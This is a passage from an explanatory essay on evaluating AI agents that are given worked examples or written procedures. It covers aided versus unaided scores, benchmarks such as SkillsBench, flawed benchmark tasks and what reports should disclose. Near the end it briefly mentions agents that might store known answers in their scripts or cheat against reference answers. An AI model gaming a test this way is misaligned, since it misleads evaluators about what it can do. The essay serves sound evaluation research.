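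The interviews explain why some teams had no such set. One team adapts its agent to each client's tools and dialogue, so one client's answers are of little use for the next. The insurance team often learns only much later whether a result was right, through a financial loss or a delay for a patient. Programming agents were an exception, because they can compile their code and run tests. Confidentiality may be another obstacle. In the accompanying survey, 69 per cent of agents in use or on trial retrieved confidential data, though that doesn't mean they were barred from seeing past answers.

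Most teams have people check the agent's work instead (74 per cent in the survey), and *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) likewise found that practitioners depend heavily on human judgement. This checking can produce reference answers over time. Pan and colleagues saw teams in personnel, infrastructure and data analysis start with a few trusted question-and-answer pairs and add more from users' requests after an expert had reviewed them. But if the expert only approves what the agent wrote, a plausible mistake can enter the collection as a correct answer, and later agents would change a correct method to match it. The payment company could guard against this by having a colleague work out a few of the fees before seeing the agent's answers.

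## Measuring what an agent can do unaided

In the invented example, a colleague spent over three hours working out ten correct fees, and the agent's aided score of 90 per cent depends partly on that work. The score measures how well the agent computes other merchants' fees when the company can give it ten correct ones, but not how well it would do at a company that has none, or whether the agent would notice by itself that the price list is unclear about refunds.

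To measure uplift, an evaluator needs the aided and unaided scores on the same withheld tasks. Otherwise, a higher score on a batch with fewer refunds could be mistaken for a benefit of the worked examples. The evaluator also has to average over several runs in each condition, because the agent chooses how to read the refund rule once per run and applies that reading to every merchant. Suppose the agent without examples got 76 of the 190 fees wrong only because it misread the rule. If it happened to read the rule correctly in a second run, it would get all 190 right, and the uplift would be minus 10 points instead of plus 30.

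### Four groups instead of two

Uplift doesn't show whether the examples helped because the agent read them or because it tested its script against them. An evaluator can separate these benefits by varying whether the agent has the ten worked examples and whether it may run and revise its script before submitting it. The scores in this table are invented.

| | May not run the script | May run and revise the script |
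|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 40% | 60% |
| Ten worked examples | 55% | 90% |

Without examples, running the script adds 20 points, which is the value of ordinary self-checks such as reading error messages. When agents can't run their script, the examples add 15 points, which is the value of reading the fees in them. When agents can run it, the examples add 30 points, which is the uplift in normal use. The evaluator subtracts the 15 points for reading from those 30 and estimates that testing against the known answers contributes the other 15, or half the uplift.

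This estimate has two weaknesses. A model that reasons before it answers can compute the bakery's fee as it reasons and compare it with €700, so agents that are not allowed to run code can still do a rough known-answer check. The evaluator would then attribute some of the benefit of checking to reading. Scores close to 100 per cent can also hide the benefit of combining examples with tests, because they leave little room for improvement. Kang and colleagues' robot experiments included three of these four groups, but the three did not all receive the same instructions.

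In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed a larger comparison of this type but have not yet reported results. It tests Skills, folders of written procedures that an agent can open while it works. Agents get no Skill, a Skill that a person picked for the task, or a whole library to choose from. The difference between the last two conditions measures how much of the benefit agents lose by failing to find the right procedure. An agent at a company with thousands of old fees in its archive would face the same problem of finding the few that help.

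The design also includes runs with the agent's memory on and runs with it off. With memory on, the agent can use what it learned in a first attempt during a second, so an evaluator could mistake the effect of memory for the effect of a Skill. The plan covers eleven models in each of four harnesses, which comes to 3,168 runs with three repeats. But the benchmark so far has only four tasks, so even that many runs would provide little evidence about other kinds of work.

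### With and without a document of private rules

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, tested agents on fifteen tasks, such as adding up a product's cost from its parts and auditing airline bookings, with and without a short document of private rules. The document for each task contained conventions, reference tables and helper functions, but never a full solution. Agents received the same instructions in both conditions. These referred to an in-house specification and told agents to apply common conventions if they couldn't find one, so agents without the document still submitted an answer.

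Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task five times with the document and five times without it. It passed 51 of the 75 attempts with the document (68 per cent) and none of those without it. With the document, the agent always passed eight tasks, sometimes passed four and never passed three. The results for those three don't show whether the document helped, because something else may also have stopped the agent.

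As in *ICLWorld*, the score without help was low largely because of how the researchers built the tasks. They planted choices that nobody could work out from the instructions, such as a baseline of 235 where 240 would be equally reasonable. The 68-point difference therefore confirms that the tasks depend on the document, but it can't be used to predict gains in ordinary work. Tian and colleagues cite smaller gains on benchmarks where the extra text is helpful but not essential. A manual for telephone support raised GPT-4.1's pass rate from 34 to 52 per cent, and scientific background notes raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 26 to 35 per cent, though both models are old.

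On the product-cost task, the researchers also tried a plausible but wrong document, which set the overhead rate at 15 per cent instead of 12 and changed two other rules. The agent failed all five attempts with it, as it had without any document, but passed all five with the correct one. At least on this task, then, the benefit came from the content of the rules rather than from having an official-looking document to follow.

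These documents contain no solved tasks to test a method against, so they are not worked examples in the sense of a known-answer check. Solved tasks might sometimes serve the same purpose. For example, the correct overhead rule adds 12 per cent at each level of assembly, so a part that costs €100 comes to €125.44 after two levels. An agent that got €112 by adding 12 per cent only once could probably work out its mistake from the difference. No group in the experiment received such answers in place of the rules.

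In another test, on building an index of publications, the researchers cut the document from 4,379 to 1,078 bytes by removing explanations and worked examples. The agent still passed on all five attempts, as it had with the full document. It evidently didn't need the examples for this task, though the test could not have detected a small benefit from them.

A low aided score doesn't always mean the help was inadequate. Qwen3.6-Plus, a second model run in a different harness, passed only 17 of 75 attempts with the documents. Tian and colleagues took two tasks it had failed every time and put the rules and data into an ordinary conversation, with no files or tools. Qwen recited all the rules correctly and produced the right result in all 20 conversations. It had understood the document, so its earlier failures probably came from trouble finding files, using tools or formatting the output.

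### Written procedures on less artificial tasks

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better estimate for tasks that agents can sometimes do without help. It tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, natural science and software. Each agent attempted every task three times with Skills and three times without. With Skills, the average pass rate rose by 16.6 points, from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

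The average probably overstates the benefit for ordinary work, because the makers rejected candidate tasks on which Skills made no measurable difference. The agents with Skills also had more text to read, and no control group received irrelevant text of the same length. Tian and colleagues used the wrong document as a control of this kind, but only for one task.

Thirteen tasks had lower pass rates with Skills. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four fewer passes in 54 attempts per condition, which could easily be chance. But Li and colleagues found a plausible cause in the logs. Some Skills led agents into a needlessly heavy procedure or replaced a better approach the agents would have chosen by themselves.

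Uplift also depended on the harness, the software around the model. Without Skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43 per cent of attempts in the Claude Code harness and 42 per cent in OpenHands. With Skills, it passed 61 per cent in Claude Code and 53 per cent in OpenHands. The uplift was therefore 18 points in Claude Code and 11 in OpenHands, and an evaluator who tested only one harness would have wrongly attributed the seven-point difference to the Skills.

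Raw gains can be hard to compare between strong and weak agents. In OpenHands, GPT-5.5 gained 15.8 points and MiniMax M2.7 gained 16.8, but GPT-5.5 started at 51.5 per cent and had less room to improve. Li and colleagues therefore also divide each agent's gain by the most it could have gained. By this measure, GPT-5.5 achieved 33 per cent of the possible improvement and MiniMax 21 per cent.

The makers required each Skill to cover a class of problems, and they rejected Skills that contained expected outputs or commands for solving one specific task. Otherwise, they write, a Skill would become "a hidden answer key". Evaluators can't apply this rule to worked examples, because a reference answer always belongs to one task. Instead, they have to control how closely the tasks shown to the agent resemble the withheld ones.

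In three combinations of model and harness, the agent first wrote its own procedures, called Skills, and then used only those. Its pass rate was 8 to 12 points lower than with no Skills. Some of the Skills it wrote were wrong, but in other cases the agent never opened them, or had too little effort left for the task after writing them. The result is only partly evidence that agents lacked the knowledge in the human-written Skills.

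### Why an evaluator might supply every aid

Evaluators who want to know the most a system can do have good reason to provide any help that a real user could. This is usually called capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and harnesses to bring out abilities that a trained model already has. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that without it, testers may greatly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have.

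The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a similar requirement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use methods that minimize underestimation of a model's abilities and match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. If attackers can find solved examples of an attack online, a test without such examples could make a dangerous model look safe.

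The argument also applies to the payment company. It has ten correct fees and will give them to its agent. If it judged the agent by the unaided score of 60 per cent, it might reject a system that would get 90 per cent right in practice. Guidelines from METR (2024) recommend trying basic elicitation first, then treating the remaining failures differently according to how easily more elicitation could fix them. One sentence about refunds would fix most of the fee agent's mistakes, so those mistakes are weak evidence about its ability to do the job.

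*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) goes further and allows people to intervene during a test. The researchers asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but needed one intervention because it had forgotten where certain credentials were. If the researchers had recorded this as a failure, they would have missed an early sign that agents may soon be able to submit apps in large numbers.

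### Why an aided score can mislead

Kapoor and colleagues also warn that unless researchers document their interventions carefully, the results of this approach can make an agent look more independent than it is. Worked examples carry the same risk. Dong and colleagues treat a score with a hand-picked Skill as an upper bound, because a person has already done what they consider the hardest part of the problem, deciding which knowledge matters.

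In the fee example, the colleague had to know how the company treats refunds to produce a correct fee for the bakery. The agent then applied that knowledge to 190 merchants, which is useful but doesn't show that it could have worked out how to treat refunds alone. The unaided score matters if the company plans to move this colleague to other work, because nobody may be left who can supply new correct fees when the price list next changes.

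The two positions mostly concern different abilities. An aided score shows what an agent can do with a company's records, while an unaided score shows what it can do where nobody has the answers yet. The code's reference to expected use suggests that an evaluator should supply worked examples if the agent will have similar ones in its real work.

### When a task makes no sense without an example

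The disagreement remains for tasks whose instructions leave out something essential, such as the refund rule. One argument is that the unaided score then measures only whether the agent guessed right, so the company should include a correct fee in every agent's instructions. The opposing argument is that a competent new employee would notice the gap and ask, and a test that supplies the answer can't show whether the agent would do so.

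Both arguments seem right about this case, so the evaluator should score the two abilities separately. One test could include the refund rule in every agent's instructions and measure whether the agent calculates correctly. A second could leave the rule out and give credit to agents that point out the ambiguity. Tian and colleagues told the agent to fall back on common conventions, so their instructions would not work for the second test.

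Some goals are hard to put into words, such as the exact tower that the robot had to build in *Encore*. The instructions for such a task should include an example of the finished result, and only further examples should count as help. A practical test of the instructions is whether a competent newcomer could do the task from them alone.

Faulty instructions can have a large effect on scores. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined 50 tasks from τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They found flaws in 25 of them. The expected actions conflicted with the airline's policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the scoring had errors in eight. On average, 13 models passed 20.8 per cent of the 50 tasks on all five attempts. When the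 researchers left out the flawed tasks, the models passed 40 per cent of the remaining 25.

The agents had not improved at any task, but the first score had included 25 flawed tasks that they could hardly ever pass consistently. The two averages imply a pass rate of under 2 per cent on those tasks. The researchers looked for flaws partly among tasks that nearly all agents failed, so they may have missed flawed tasks that agents passed.

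Worked examples would make such flaws harder to interpret. If the shown answers conflicted with the airline's policy in the same ways as the withheld ones, an agent could learn to reproduce the benchmark's mistakes. Its aided score would then rise even though it was following the policy less closely.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can interpret an aided score only if they know what help the agent had. For the fee example, a report could give the main facts in a few lines.

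| What to report | Entry for the fee example |
|---|---|
| Number and choice of shown tasks | 10 of 200 merchants, drawn at random |
| What the agent saw | The ten correct fees, after its first attempt |
| Likeness to the withheld tasks | Same month, price list and payment file |
| Attempts | Three versions of the script on the shown tasks, one submission for the rest |
| Source of the answers | A colleague, 20 minutes per fee |
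| Aided score | 171 of 190 (90%) |
| Unaided score | 114 of 190 (60%) |

Unless a report gives each agent's scores with and without help, readers may compare one agent's aided score with another's unaided score. In *SkillsBench*, GLM 5.1 passed 58.4 per cent of attempts with Skills and 32.7 per cent without them. The weaker MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9 per cent with Skills, so a table showing only that figure and GLM's unaided score would put MiniMax ahead.

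An unaided score can also reflect unintended help. Suppose an evaluator sees the agent wrongly subtract refunds, adds a sentence about refunds to the instructions and runs the test again. The agent still has no worked examples, but the new sentence gives it information the evaluator got from the correct fees. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, therefore asks evaluators to record every change to the prompt, the reason for it and its effect.

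NAAIMES also recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score only. The guidance formally excludes agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. With a benchmark of 50 tasks, the final set would contain 10 to 15, and a score of 50 per cent would have a standard error of 13 to 16 percentage points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a larger final set seems wiser for small benchmarks.

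The report should also name the benchmark version. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used 87 tasks from *SkillsBench*, while two earlier papers used 86 and 85. Only 79 of the 87 were also in the set of 86, and some of those had since changed, so the published scores are not directly comparable.

The harness needs to be specified just as precisely. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the average reward on τ-bench changed by 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on which of the benchmark's own harnesses ran the agent. That is more than the uplift from Skills in any combination that Li and colleagues tested.

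### What published papers leave out

CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, wrote when announcing draft guidance on benchmark evaluations that consistent practices for transparency "are only beginning to emerge". *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), an audit of published papers, supports this. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began the audit after finding two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on the same benchmark. The reports had used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading the two researchers still could not tell which figure to cite.

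Twelve well-known papers that each introduced a benchmark were graded on how fully they disclosed five kinds of information: the exact benchmark and tasks, the harness, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. For each kind, a paper got 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported what it cost to run the agents or identified the software environment precisely enough for someone else to recreate it.

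Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute part of the gap to the harness category, which doesn't apply to the older benchmarks. Their grades don't support this, because the average for agent papers falls to 0.36 without that category. The sample is small, though, and a single auditor graded every paper once. The audit also covered only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it can't show whether later papers that report scores on them disclose more.

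None of the five categories covers worked examples, so a paper could get full marks without mentioning that its agent had seen the answers to ten similar tasks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also offer a template for recording each run, but it stores the instructions only as a hash, a kind of fingerprint. Someone who already has the instructions can check them against the hash, but nobody can recover worked examples from it. The template would need separate fields for the number of tasks shown, how the evaluator chose them, and the agent's score without them.

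Even a complete form records only what help was available, so someone has to read the log of the agent's work to learn how it used that help. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that logs contain everything the agent received, each step it took, its final submission and the grader's decision. If the log omits the instructions, a reader may be unable to tell a permitted use of a known answer from cheating.

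A log of the fee agent's work would show whether it computed the ten fees before it saw the correct ones, how many versions it tried, and whether it stored any of the fees in its script. Logs can also show why help failed. In the *SkillsBench* logs, agents usually opened the Skill for their task, so many of the remaining failures happened after the agent had found the right procedure.

Companies may not want to publish logs that contain their customers' data or their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details or letting independent evaluators read the logs under restricted access. The payment company could publish the table of basic facts without revealing any merchant's fee.
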